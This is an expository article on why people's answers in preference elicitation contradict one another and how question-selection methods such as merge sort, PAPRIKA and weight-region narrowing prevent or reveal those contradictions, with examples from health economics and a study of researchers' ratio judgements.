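# Consistency of User Responses in Preference Elicitation

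## What utility judgements are and how answers can contradict each other

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people questions to learn what they prefer and by how much. Economists use it to put a value on cleaner air or a protected wetland, health researchers use it to weigh years of illness against years of good health, and software designers use it to recommend flights, apartments or cars. The answers, called utility judgements, are usually used to build a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. A person may judge only which of two things is better, or also how much better it is, in money, in years of life or as a multiple.

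People's utility judgements often conflict, and the conflicts can change a study's results. In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, patients valued descriptions of life with different amounts of treatment, and 17 participants (33%) gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers included everyone, the loss of quality of life from more physiotherapy or another inhaled medicine was too small to distinguish from chance, but they found significant differences after excluding those 17.

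### Rankings and scales with magnitudes

The least demanding kind of utility function records only the order of a person's preferences. It gives option A at least as high a number as option B exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. Any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2 and 3 describe a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 900 do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks transitivity, and their answers form a cycle. No numbers fit a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher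 than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Decision theorists defend transitivity partly with the money pump, a series of trades that can leave someone with intransitive preferences holding the option they started with and less money. Suppose someone owns A, likes B at least as much as A, and likes C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. They should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that transitivity can nonetheless fail when a different feature stands out in each comparison, such as speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. The dispute is unsettled, but no utility function can represent cyclic preferences, even if they are defensible.

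Often a ranking is not enough, because it doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. Bangkok might be almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and the ranking would be the same. To find out, one can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. The method assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances.

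The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok is at 4 and the gaps keep their proportions. But the ratios between scores change. Cardiff has 1.33 times Bangkok's score on the original scale and 1.25 times on the new one. So "how many times better?" has no definite answer until somebody fixes a zero, a point at which an option is worth nothing. Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, presents a small web tool that asks people how many times as valuable one research document is as another, and assumes for this purpose that all research has positive value.

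A program needs a person's answers to fit one function because it has to rank options that the person never sees. A travel planner or product configurator may generate more options than anyone can compare, and *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints* (Faltings, Pu and Zhang, 2005) notes that filtering them depends on an accurate model of the user's preferences. According to *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), most decision support systems represent these preferences as a utility function, with a value for each attribute of an option and a weight for how much the attribute matters. When no function satisfies all the answers, the designer has to either choose which answer to override or ask the person again.

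### The question formats

Seven ways of asking recur in the research.

| Format | What the person does | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two options | An order between them |
| Ratio judgement | Says how many times as valuable one option is as another | A multiple |
| Rating scale | Places an option between two extremes, such as 0 and 100 | A position on the scale |
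| Stated price | Names the most they would pay for an option, or the least they would take to give it up | A sum of money |
| Standard gamble | Weighs a health state against a gamble between full health and death | The chance of full health at which the two are equally good |
| Time trade-off | Weighs a longer life in poor health against a shorter one in full health | The shorter time divided by the longer |
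| Example critiquing | Looks at results that a program proposes and says what to change | A new or revised criterion |

Health economists developed the standard gamble and the time trade-off to value states of health on a scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1, as Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. Some states get negative values because people consider them worse than death. The standard gamble works like the traveller's lottery. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025) describe a choice between living in a given state for certain and taking a treatment with chance *p* of full health and chance 1 − *p* of immediate death. The utility of the state is the value of *p* at which the person has no preference. The time trade-off involves no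 risk. In an example from *Prospective inter‐individual analysis of quality‐adjusted life years (QALYs) in brain tumor patients*, a patient who would accept 7 years in perfect health in place of 10 years with paralysis on one side of the body values the paralysed state at 0.7.

In example critiquing, the program starts by showing the user a few complete solutions instead of asking questions. The user criticises them, and the program revises its model and shows more until the user picks one. Faltings and colleagues favour this method because people are often unaware of a preference until they see a proposal that violates it. A traveller may not think to mention an airport they dislike until they see an itinerary that has them changing planes there.

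The formats that give a program the most information tend to be hard for people to answer. Most employees can say that they prefer more holiday to less, but Pommeranz and colleagues note that few would find it natural to say that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. Fusiak and colleagues had 123 people, most of them highly educated, try five methods on an imaginary treatment decision. Participants rated whether each method had let them express which treatment they preferred, and a series of pairwise comparisons scored 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the standard gamble and 3.5 for the time trade-off. But one pairwise comparison yields only an order, so a program needs a series of them, and a model of how attributes combine, to work out any magnitudes.

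### Five kinds of contradiction

Decision theorists discuss cycles more than any other kind of contradiction. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked people in Israel to compare ways of dividing a public budget, and some of the answers formed cycles. In one, a split of 25–50–25 per cent was preferred to 42–32–26, which was preferred to 25–32–43, which was preferred to 25–50–25. Such cycles were uncommon, and 69 of 76 people gave fully transitive answers within every group of options.

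Magnitudes can clash where the order is sound. Sempere gives three ratio judgements as an illustration:

- A is 2 times as valuable as B.
- B is 10 times as valuable as C.
- A is 100 times as valuable as C.

All three answers are consistent with ranking A first, B second and C last. But multiplying the A-to-B and B-to-C ratios gives 2 × 10 = 20, while the direct answer for A to C is 100, five times as much. If each option had one fixed value, the two figures would be equal, because (A/B) × (B/C) = A/C. Any set of values for these options must therefore depart from at least one of the answers, and fitting a function means deciding which ones and by how much.

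The example separates two standards. Answers have ordinal consistency when they contain no cycle, so that some ranking agrees with all of them. They have cardinal consistency when the stated sizes also agree. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (Greco, Siraj and Lundy, 2021) defines this agreement by multiplication. If price matters *p* times as much as speed, and speed *q* times as much as looks, then price must matter *pq* times as much as looks. Cardinal consistency guarantees ordinal consistency, but not the reverse. A procedure can therefore ensure ordinal consistency without ensuring cardinal consistency, as Sempere's tool does by choosing its comparisons with a sorting method that never produces a cycle. Sometimes the response scale causes the inconsistency. Greco and colleagues mention scales that run only from 1 to 9, on which a person who has answered 3 for one pair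 and 4 for the next cannot give the 12 that consistency requires for the remaining pair.

People also sometimes value a plainly worse option more highly than a better one. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, asked people to rate levels of health problems on a scale from 0 ("extreme problems") to 100 ("no problems"). In a pilot with 20 people, 14 gave some ratings that went against the wording, such as putting slight problems below moderate ones. A single pair of ratings like this is enough to show that something has gone wrong, because the descriptions make clear which level is better.

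People can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Sempere's article shows two sets of comparisons of the same research documents, made with different versions of the tool, whose multiples differ a good deal. Each set may be consistent on its own, so a program that asks each question only once cannot detect this instability.

The last kind is disagreement between formats. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. Forty-one percent of respondents chose the air quality but put the higher price on the computer. These answers violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Physical measurement usually meets that assumption. The heavier of two objects is heavier whether we compare them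 on a pan balance or weigh them one at a time on a sliding scale. But a person stating preferences can be consistent within each format and still give two different rankings.

### Retrieved and constructed preferences

How a designer should handle a contradiction depends on where the answers come from. One view is that people already have preferences and report them with some error. The other is that people often have no existing preference and work one out while answering. Slovic quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compare these views to those of baseball umpires. An umpire who says he calls pitches as he sees them believes each pitch is already a ball or a strike, though he may misjudge it. An umpire who says a pitch is nothing until he calls it believes that his call makes it a ball or a strike.

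If people retrieve their preferences, a contradiction means that at least one answer is a response error, which departs from the person's own preference because of a slip, inattention or misunderstanding. Clearer questions should make such errors rarer, and if the errors are random, more answers should average them out. The South African survey fits this view well. After the pilot, Moolla and colleagues changed some of the wording, retrained the interviewers and had them query odd ratings. The rate of illogical answers then fell considerably, whereas people who really preferred moderate problems to slight ones would have kept saying so. Almost all the remaining illogical answers came from interviews by one person who was new to the work.

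Slovic thinks the evidence as a whole favours the view that people construct their preferences when asked, at least for choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar. Drawing on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, he argues that in such cases people use various strategies rather than reading their preferences off a "master list". They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, or ignore whatever the options have in common, and the form of the question affects which strategy they use. In one of his examples, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they chose directly, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved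 more lives. Carelessness alone would tend to pull both results towards an even split, so a gap this wide suggests that the two tasks led people to weigh lives and money differently.

On this view, two conflicting answers can both be sincere, and there may be no earlier preference to check them against. Averaging repeated answers does not help much, since a question format that biases answers in one direction will do so again next time. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology, and call for a "building code" to prevent faults in how people construct their values. Greco and colleagues instead treat inconsistent ratio judgements as a sign that one person holds several coherent orderings at once, and they keep the full range of possible values rather than reducing it to a single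 set.

A person may also have no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which is about the human ratings that companies use to train language models. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues. Such answers are not evidence of what a person values, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude them or give them less weight. They would keep answers that people construct from real considerations, as a weak signal of preference. For example, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a mild preference for A.

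Consistent answers alone don't show that a rater understood the question as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else. That rater may give the same answers every time and pass every check for contradictions.

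## Choosing comparisons so that no circular answer can occur

Answers can only form a cycle if the program asks for the comparison that completes it. If someone has chosen A over B and B over C, the program can prevent a cycle among the three by never asking them to compare A with C. It can rule out all cycles this way, however carelessly people answer, but only if it chooses the pairs itself instead of letting users choose them.

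### Asking only about open pairs

Circular answers cannot occur if each question compares two options whose order is still open after the earlier answers. *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* (Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) uses this rule to find the best of a set of movies or photos from many people's comparisons. After each answer, the program works out everything that follows by transitivity. If the answers put X over Y and Y over Z, it records X over Z and drops the question about X and Z.

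The proof that this prevents cycles is short, as long as every answer names a winner:

1. Suppose a cycle does appear, and the answer that completes it is "A over B".
2. The rest of the cycle leads from B back to A, for example through B over C, C over D and D over A.
3. Those answers all came earlier, and by transitivity they already put B over A.
4. The order of A and B was therefore settled, and the program would not have asked about them.

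Once no open pairs remain, every pair has an order and there are no cycles, so the answers fit a single ranking. The proof doesn't depend on how the person answers, so even someone who clicks at random will end up with a transitive ranking.

How many questions the rule saves depends on the answers. The software company 1000minds gives a small example in *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, an account of its own product. One person ranks X over Y and then Y over Z, which implies X over Z without a third question. A second person ranks X over Y but Z over Y. Those answers don't determine the order of X and Z, so this person has to answer a third question.

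To see how often cycles arise without the rule, Asudeh and colleagues had online workers compare every pair of 10 photos on colour, sharpness and landscape. Students did the same for 10 US cities on weather, living expenses and job opportunities. There were 2.9 cycles per 100 question outcomes in one experiment and 2.2 in the other. Each experiment had 135 outcomes (45 pairs on three criteria), so that is only three or four cycles. But each outcome pooled several people's votes, which evens out many individual mistakes, so one person's answers could well contain more cycles.

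### Merge sort

Merge sort, a standard sorting method, satisfies the rule without checking it. It repeatedly halves the list until only single items are left, then merges them back together in order. To merge two sorted lists, the program asks which of their top items is better, moves the winner to the result, and repeats. When one list runs out, the program adds the rest of the other without further questions.

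Take a list of four items and a person whose own order is A, B, C, D:

1. The program asks about A and B. The person picks A, so the first half is (A, B).
2. It asks about C and D. The person picks C, so the second half is (C, D).
3. It compares the two top items, A and C. The person picks A, which takes first place.
4. It compares B and C. The person picks B, which takes second place, and C and D follow.

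The program has now ordered all six pairs using four answers. It never asked about A and D or B and D, because A and B both beat C, and C beats D. Some other orders take five questions, which is the maximum.

Merge sort never requires a comparison whose result already follows from earlier answers. At each step, the user compares the top items of two ranked lists, and the algorithm removes the winner from its list. Earlier answers could settle the order of the current top items only if one of them ranked above an item already removed from its own list. This is impossible because the algorithm removes each list's items from best to worst.

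Merging two sorted lists takes at most one question fewer than the total number of items, since each question places one item and the last item needs no question. With 15 items, the program sorts 8 with at most 17 questions and the other 7 with at most 14, then merges the two lists with at most 14 more. That is at most 45 questions, compared with 105 for asking about every possible pair. For 100 items, the figures are 573 and 4,950.

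No method can do much better. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the minimum number of questions as the base-2 logarithm of *n*!, the number of possible orders of *n* items. Fifteen items have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and a question with two answers can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining, so some people will have to answer at least 41 questions.

The web tool in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* uses merge sort to choose its pairs. In a companion code package, *Utility Tools*, a single function runs the sort on the stored answers and, if a comparison is missing, returns that pair as the next question. The package's documentation warns that the list must stay in its original order. If a developer shuffles it when the user reloads the page, the sort will need different pairs. The stored answers may already imply the order of some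 of these pairs, and asking about them can create a cycle.

### When people can answer "equal"

In the proof above, we assumed that the user picks a winner in every comparison. Many interfaces also offer a button for a tie, and the designer has to decide what a tie implies.

One option is to treat tied items as having exactly the same value. If A equals B and B beats C, then A beats C. The program can handle A and B as a single item from then on, and the proof still holds. This saves many questions, since 14 answers are enough to establish that all 15 items are equal. But small differences add up. A commuter may call journeys of 30 and 31 minutes equal, and also 31 and 32, and so on up to 60. The program would then treat a 60-minute journey as equal to a 30-minute one.

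For Asudeh and colleagues, a tie means only that two options are "equally good or incomparable". A tie can also reflect disagreement. If one person votes for the first movie, two vote for the second and two have no preference, neither movie reaches the 60% needed to win, and the program records a tie. So if A ties with B and B beats C, those results don't determine how A compares with C, and people may still have to compare them directly.

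Asking about A and C can produce a contradiction. If the answer is "C over A", then B beats C and C beats A, so B should beat A, which conflicts with the recorded tie between A and B. Asudeh and colleagues use a second rule to change the new answer to a tie between A and C. They prefer a tie to "A over C" because it is closer to what people answered. The contradiction depends on the order of the questions. If B over C and C over A had come first, the program would have inferred B over A and never asked about that pair.

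These looser ties make the method less efficient. If all 15 items tie, the program has to ask about all 105 pairs, because no tie settles any other pair. Cycles can also return when the program combines several criteria. Suppose one phone counts as better than another if it wins on at least one criterion and loses on none:

- Phone X beats Y on battery life and ties with it on screen and camera.
- Phone Y beats Z on screen and ties with it on the other two.
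- Phone Z beats X on camera and ties with it on the other two.

The answers on each criterion contain no cycles, but overall X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A designer who uses looser ties therefore has to check the combined result as well as each criterion. The button's wording should also match how its answers are treated. "Equally good" suits the first meaning, and "no preference" suits the second.

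### Trade-offs between attributes

Programs can skip many more questions when the options are combinations of attributes. *A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings* (Hansen and Ombler, 2008) introduced PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives"). The method assumes that each level of each attribute is worth some number of points and that an option's value is the sum of its points. The person compares imaginary options, and the method looks for point values that reproduce the answers.

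Apartments that may or may not have a short commute, a balcony and a parking space come in eight kinds, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one apartment has everything the other has and more, so it dominates the other and the program doesn't need to ask about them. The remaining nine pairs reduce to six different questions, because any feature that both apartments have or both lack cancels out. For example, choosing between a short commute and a balcony is the same question whether both apartments have parking or neither does.

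Suppose the person prefers the short commute to the balcony and the balcony to the parking space. By transitivity, they also prefer the commute to the parking space. They must also prefer the commute with parking to the balcony alone, and the commute with the balcony to parking alone. The only question left is whether they prefer a balcony and a parking space together to a short commute, so three answers rank all eight apartments. Ties can reduce the number of questions further, since PAPRIKA treats "they are equal" as an exact equality of points. If the commute and the balcony are equal, and the balcony is preferred to parking, then two answers are enough to rank all the apartments, because the balcony with parking must be preferred to the commute.

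Real applications are much larger. Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 combinations and almost 8.4 million pairs. For six attributes with three or four levels, simulations by 1000minds gave an average of 42 questions, ranging from 30 to 60. The company reports that most people can answer four to six a minute. These questions cover trade-offs between only two attributes at a time, so they would not settle the apartment example's last question, which involves three. Users can go on to such questions, but the company considers two or three attributes at a time enough for most purposes.

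1000minds also says that PAPRIKA guarantees consistent answers. It does, but partly because it assumes that the points for separate features can be added. Someone may prefer a balcony to a parking space if their commute is short enough to walk, but prefer the parking space if the commute is long. PAPRIKA asks them to choose between the two only once, with everything else equal, and applies the answer to both situations. The answer will be wrong for this person in one of them, and no contradiction will appear in their answers.

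*Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) describes a system that sometimes asks a second question to find out whether a preference holds in context. The system learns how people want software controls laid out. A user may prefer a slider to a drop-down list for setting the lights in a classroom, but sliders take more room and may force the system to spread the controls over several tabs. When a small change affects the rest of the screen, the system also asks the user to compare the full layouts.

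### Narrowing down the weights

A program can keep track of every set of weights that would explain the answers so far, instead of keeping a list of pairs. Gajos and Weld give each property of an interface a weight. They score a layout by multiplying each weight by how strongly the property is present and adding the results, with lower scores being better. If a user prefers one layout to another, the preferred layout's score must be no higher than the other's. Each answer is therefore a linear inequality that only some sets of weights satisfy.

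An example with two attributes shows how this prevents contradictions. Suppose a traveller's weight for cheapness is *w*, between 0 and 1, and the weight for speed is 1 − *w*. Flight P scores 0.8 for cheapness and 0.4 for speed, while flight Q scores 0.5 and 0.6. P is better if 0.3*w* is greater than 0.2(1 − *w*), so when *w* is above 0.4. If the traveller picks P, the program discards all weights below 0.4. A second pair of flights might divide the weights at 0.7, and if the traveller picks the faster one, *w* must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. A third pair that divides them at 0.2 would be pointless, since every remaining weight implies the same answer.

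With three attributes whose weights add up to 1, the possible weights form a triangle, and each question divides it with a straight line. With more attributes, the line becomes a plane. If the plane cuts through the inside of the region that fits the earlier answers, some weights remain whichever answer the user gives. If it misses that region, the answer already follows from the earlier ones, and the program should skip the question. Because the program starts with a nonempty region and only asks questions that leave weights on both sides, at least one set of weights always fits all the answers.

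Keeping the region of possible weights from becoming empty rules out cycles and also other conflicts between answers. If the program had asked about the third pair of flights, and the traveller's choice had implied a *w* below 0.2, no weight would have fitted all three answers. There would still have been no cycle, because no flight appeared in more than one question.

*Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements* (2013) makes a similar distinction between necessary and possible preferences. A preference is necessary if it holds under every value function that fits the answers, and possible if it holds under at least one. Only pairs that could still be ranked either way are worth asking about. The paper also calculates the probability of each possible preference, which can help choose the next question. Asking about a pair whose two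 orders are equally probable rules out about half of the remaining functions, so ten such questions would leave roughly a thousandth of them.

The method has two weak points. First, an "equal" answer restricts the weights to the dividing line, so a person who gives that answer for two options that are merely close will exclude their own true weights. Second, the guarantee covers only questions the program chose. Gajos and Weld also learn from changes users make to an interface on their own initiative, so they fit the weights in a way that tolerates contradictions.

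### Ranges for numerical answers

The same idea works when people answer with a number. Bradley and Frey (1975), in *Bounds for Preference Function Assessment*, studied questions in which people name the certain amount they value as much as a given gamble. Given a consistent set of answers, their method computes the lowest and highest next answers that would keep the set consistent.

Suppose €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1, and a person says that an even chance of either is worth €40 to them. Then €40 has a utility of 0.5. We then ask them what an even chance of €0 or €40 is worth. This gamble has a utility of 0.25. If we assume only that more money is better, any answer between €0 and €40 is possible.

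Bradley and Frey also give results for risk-averse people, for whom the range is narrower. Each extra euro is worth no more to such a person than the one before. The first €20 must therefore bring at least half the utility of €40, so the answer can't be above €20. Each euro below €40 must also be worth at least as much as the average euro between €40 and €100, which is worth 0.5/60. Reducing the amount from €40 by €30 therefore lowers utility to 0.25 or less, so the answer can't be below €10. If the program instead offers a guaranteed €20 and asks what chance of €100, with €0 otherwise, would be equally good, the answer must lie between 25% and 33%.

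It seems better to let a slider go past these computed limits, and use them to check answers, than to make inconsistent answers impossible. A person who wants to answer €25 may have misjudged the first gamble, or may not be averse to risk. A slider that stops at €20 would record €20 and lose that information.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

All these methods prevent contradictions by not asking the questions that could reveal them. In the earlier example, the true order of the four items is A, B, C, D. The person sorts the halves correctly into (A, B) and (C, D), but slips once in the merge and picks C over A, which puts C first. The person then correctly picks A over D and B over D, so the final order is C, A, B, D. Two pairs are now in the wrong order: C is above A because of the slip, and above B because A was already ranked above B. The program has recorded no contradiction because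 it never compared B with C. If it had, the person would have picked B, and the mistake would have shown up as a cycle of B over C, C over A, and A over B.

A single mistake can put more pairs in the wrong order when the list is longer. Suppose 15 items have the true order A to O, and the program is merging A–H with I–O. If the person wrongly picks I over A in the first comparison, the program ranks I above all eight items in the first list, so eight pairs are wrong. If the person had compared all 105 pairs, the same mistake would have produced seven three-item cycles, each containing A, I and one of the items from B to H.

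If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, they will give 4.5 wrong answers to 45 questions on average. The chance that all 45 are right is below 1%. None of the errors will show up as a contradiction, so the final ranking will look as orderly as one without mistakes.

The same thing happens if a person's preferences really are circular. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the program sorts the first two items on its list before merging in the third. The list A, B, C gives the ranking C, A, B. The list B, C, A gives A, B, C, and the list C, A, B gives B, C, A. Each ranking takes two questions and shows no contradiction, but the winner depends on the initial order of the list.

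Human preferences between models can contain cycles, so *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares its ranking with the one that the same sorting method would produce if every answer matched the true preference for that pair. This fairly measures the effect of wrong answers, but the ranking still depends on the sorting method.

### How much repetition would help

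If errors are random, a program can reduce them by asking the same question several times. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a procedure that repeats a question until one answer leads the other by a set number. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the leading answer has a 1 in 730 chance of being wrong at a lead of three, and a 1 in 6,562 chance at a lead of four.

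Suppose a designer wants at most a 5% chance of any error in sorting 15 items. With 45 comparisons, each can have about a 0.11% chance of error. A lead of three just misses this target, so the program needs a lead of four, which means asking each question about five times on average. The total is then about 225 questions, more than twice as many as asking once about every pair.

Longer lists need more repetition per comparison because there are more places for an error to occur. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* shows that if merge sort simply repeats each question, and the total number of questions stays within a fixed multiple of the error-free minimum, the chance of at least one mistake doesn't approach zero as the list grows. Gu and Xu found a method that needs fewer questions. It first places most items roughly, with few repetitions, and reserves careful questioning for items that end up close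 together. For long lists with 10% errors, it needs about 2.28 × *n* log₂ *n* questions, compared with *n* log₂ *n* without errors. They also proved that no method can do substantially better.

These results assume that each repetition gives the person a fresh chance to be right. In practice, people may remember their earlier answer or misread the question the same way each time. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the extreme case, in which the same pair always gets the same answer. Repetition is then useless, and no method can reliably recover the true order. A method can only limit how far items end up from their proper places. Their algorithm compares each item with several others, so that correct answers can outweigh a wrong one. If fewer than a quarter of answers are wrong, it keeps the largest displacement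 among *n* items roughly proportional to log *n* and the sum of all displacements roughly proportional to *n*. They prove that no algorithm can improve on those growth rates.

### Whether to ask redundant questions

The case against redundant questions is mostly about effort. Asking about all 105 pairs takes more than twice as long as merge sort, and tired people are likely to make more mistakes. Cycles were also rare when Asudeh and colleagues looked for them, and most people in the Israeli budget study gave fully transitive answers. Some errors are harmless too, such as putting the two worst options in the wrong order when a program only needs to find the best one.

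However, if a program asks no redundant questions, researchers can't distinguish a careful person from one who always clicks the option on the left. If the questions in the cystic fibrosis study had made inconsistency impossible, the researchers could not have identified the 17 people they excluded. Klein, Moskowitz and colleagues (1985) make the same point about gambles in *Simplified Assessment of Single and Multi-Attribute Utility Functions*. Three answers are enough to determine which of eight broad shapes a person's utility function has, but an analyst needs more to test the person's consistency. Even 1000minds, which advertises how few questions PAPRIKA needs, suggests answering some or all of them again to check reliability.

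The arguments for a few extra questions seem stronger, at least when the ranking matters, because a program can get much of the benefit without asking about every pair. After a merge sort, it can ask about items that are two places apart in the result, unless it has already compared them. Asking about C and B exposes the slip in the ranking C, A, B, D, and asking about I and B does the same in the longer example. If the person has made only one slip and answers the extra questions correctly, this check will catch it whenever it put more than one pair in the wrong order. For 15 items, the check adds at most 13 questions, for a total of 58.

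The check can't catch a mistake that only swaps two neighbours in the ranking. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the person picks B over A, their other answers can all be correct and still fit the order B, A, C, D. Even asking about all 105 pairs wouldn't expose the mistake. The program can only find it by asking about the same pair again.

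## Contradictions when people say how many times better one thing is

Merge sort rules out cycles, but people can still contradict themselves about how many times better one item is than another. Suppose that in the earlier sort of four items, the person also says how many times as valuable the better item is. They say that A is 2 times as valuable as B, and later that A is 100 times as valuable as C. The program then asks about B and C, because the earlier choices don't settle their order. But the two ratios imply that B is 50 times as valuable as C, so any other answer is a contradiction. Saying that C is better than B would badly contradict the ratios, yet the person's choices would still fit the ranking A, C, B.

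### How many answers are redundant

Among *n* items, only *n* − 1 ratios can be chosen independently. If one item is the unit, each of the others needs one ratio linking it to the unit, directly or through other items. Every other ratio then follows by multiplication or division. Greco and colleagues call such a set of *n* − 1 independent judgements a spanning tree.

A merge sort always collects at least one such set. The program has to compare each item with the one just below it in the final ranking, because no other answers could settle their order. With 15 items, this gives 14 neighbour ratios, which fix the value of every item relative to the others. If the sort takes 45 questions, the other 31 answers are consistent only if each equals the product of the neighbour ratios between its two items.

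That is a much harder standard than avoiding cycles, because each redundant question has exactly one consistent answer. Fully consistent sets of answers are rare even on a coarse scale. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, consider four items with 17 possible answers per pair. Of the 24,137,569 possible sets, only 343 are fully consistent, or about one in 70,000. Designers should therefore expect some inconsistency from everybody and measure how much there is.

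### Six researchers and 15 documents

Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes a 2022 trial of the utility function extractor, a web tool. The six participants were researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Each spent one to two hours judging 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The tool used merge sort to choose which pairs to compare, and participants could type any number, including fractions, for how many times better one document was than the other.

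Sempere had hoped to turn the group's pooled estimates into a standard unit of research value. The rankings were similar enough to make this seem possible, with a few exceptions, such as one participant who rated one of their own posts well above where the others put it. But researchers who agreed on which of two documents was more valuable could disagree by several powers of ten about how many times more valuable it was.

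They also disagreed with themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers about four documents, labelled J to M, were:

- M is 2 times as valuable as L.
- L is 100 times as valuable as K.
- K is 2 times as valuable as J.
- M is 33 times as valuable as J.

The first three answers multiply to 400, about 12 times the direct answer. Gavin Leech was trying to be consistent, and Sempere thought he mostly succeeded. But the ratio between one pair of his items was 10 when calculated one way and 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 when calculated another way.

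Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data to see how typical such clashes were. Moss found the set of values that best fitted each person's answers, then measured how far the answers differed from it. For five of the six participants, a typical answer was too high or too low by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8. Leech's factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four outlying answers. This comparison slightly favours Leech, because Moss did not remove the other participants' worst answers. Still, it suggests that a few very bad answers can make a mostly careful person look like the least consistent of the group.

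A study this small can show that large contradictions happen, but not how common they are. Sempere chose the participants, all from one movement, and picked the two clashes as illustrations. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the data can't separate a change of mind from trouble with numbers. The true value of these documents is also unknown, so either 400 or 33 may be closer to Yagudin's considered opinion. Sempere thinks participants would have been more consistent with more time, but the study didn't test this.

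Ratios also fail to multiply in health research. The person trade-off method asks how many people with one condition a programme would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number of people with another. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) found the same failure in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*. They still consider the method promising, but call the failure unsatisfactory and want ways to reduce it.

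### Why the ratios fail to multiply

Ordinary random error may be enough to explain Yagudin's answers. Four answers make up the loop from M to J and back, and their errors multiply. If each answer is typically off by a factor of 2.4 and the errors are independent, the two routes would typically differ by a factor of about 5.7, and by a factor of 12 or more in roughly one loop in seven. Leech's two routes differ by a factor of 5,000, which is far too much for errors of that size to explain.

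People may also compress large ratios, saying 40 for something they value 100 times as much. Compression does not always cause contradictions. Suppose someone always reports the square root of the true ratio. If A is worth 4 times B, and B is worth 25 times C, they will say 2 and 5. For A and C, they will say 10, the square root of 100. All three answers are wrong, but they are consistent, because 2 × 5 = 10. The same is true if the person raises every ratio to any other fixed power, which is how the psychologist Stanley Stevens thought people judged ratios. Other distortions do cause contradictions. If A is worth 10 times B, and B is worth 10 times C, someone who is accurate up to 10 but says 40 for 100 will answer 10, 10 and 40, although the first two answers imply 100.

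Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, cite several experiments on the perception of stimuli that rejected both the hypothesis that people report ratios accurately and the hypothesis that they report them raised to a fixed power. In their own experiment on ratio estimates, such distortions caused more of the inconsistency than random error did. This is the best evidence for any of the proposed causes. But a fixed distortion can't alone explain Yagudin's answers. Those answers place the range from K to L within the larger range from J to M, so the ratio of M to J must be larger than the ratio of L to K. Even someone who compresses heavily should give the larger ratio the larger number, but Yagudin gave 100 for L and K and only 33 for M and J. Leech's longer route has a similar problem, since a single step of it was already 10,000.

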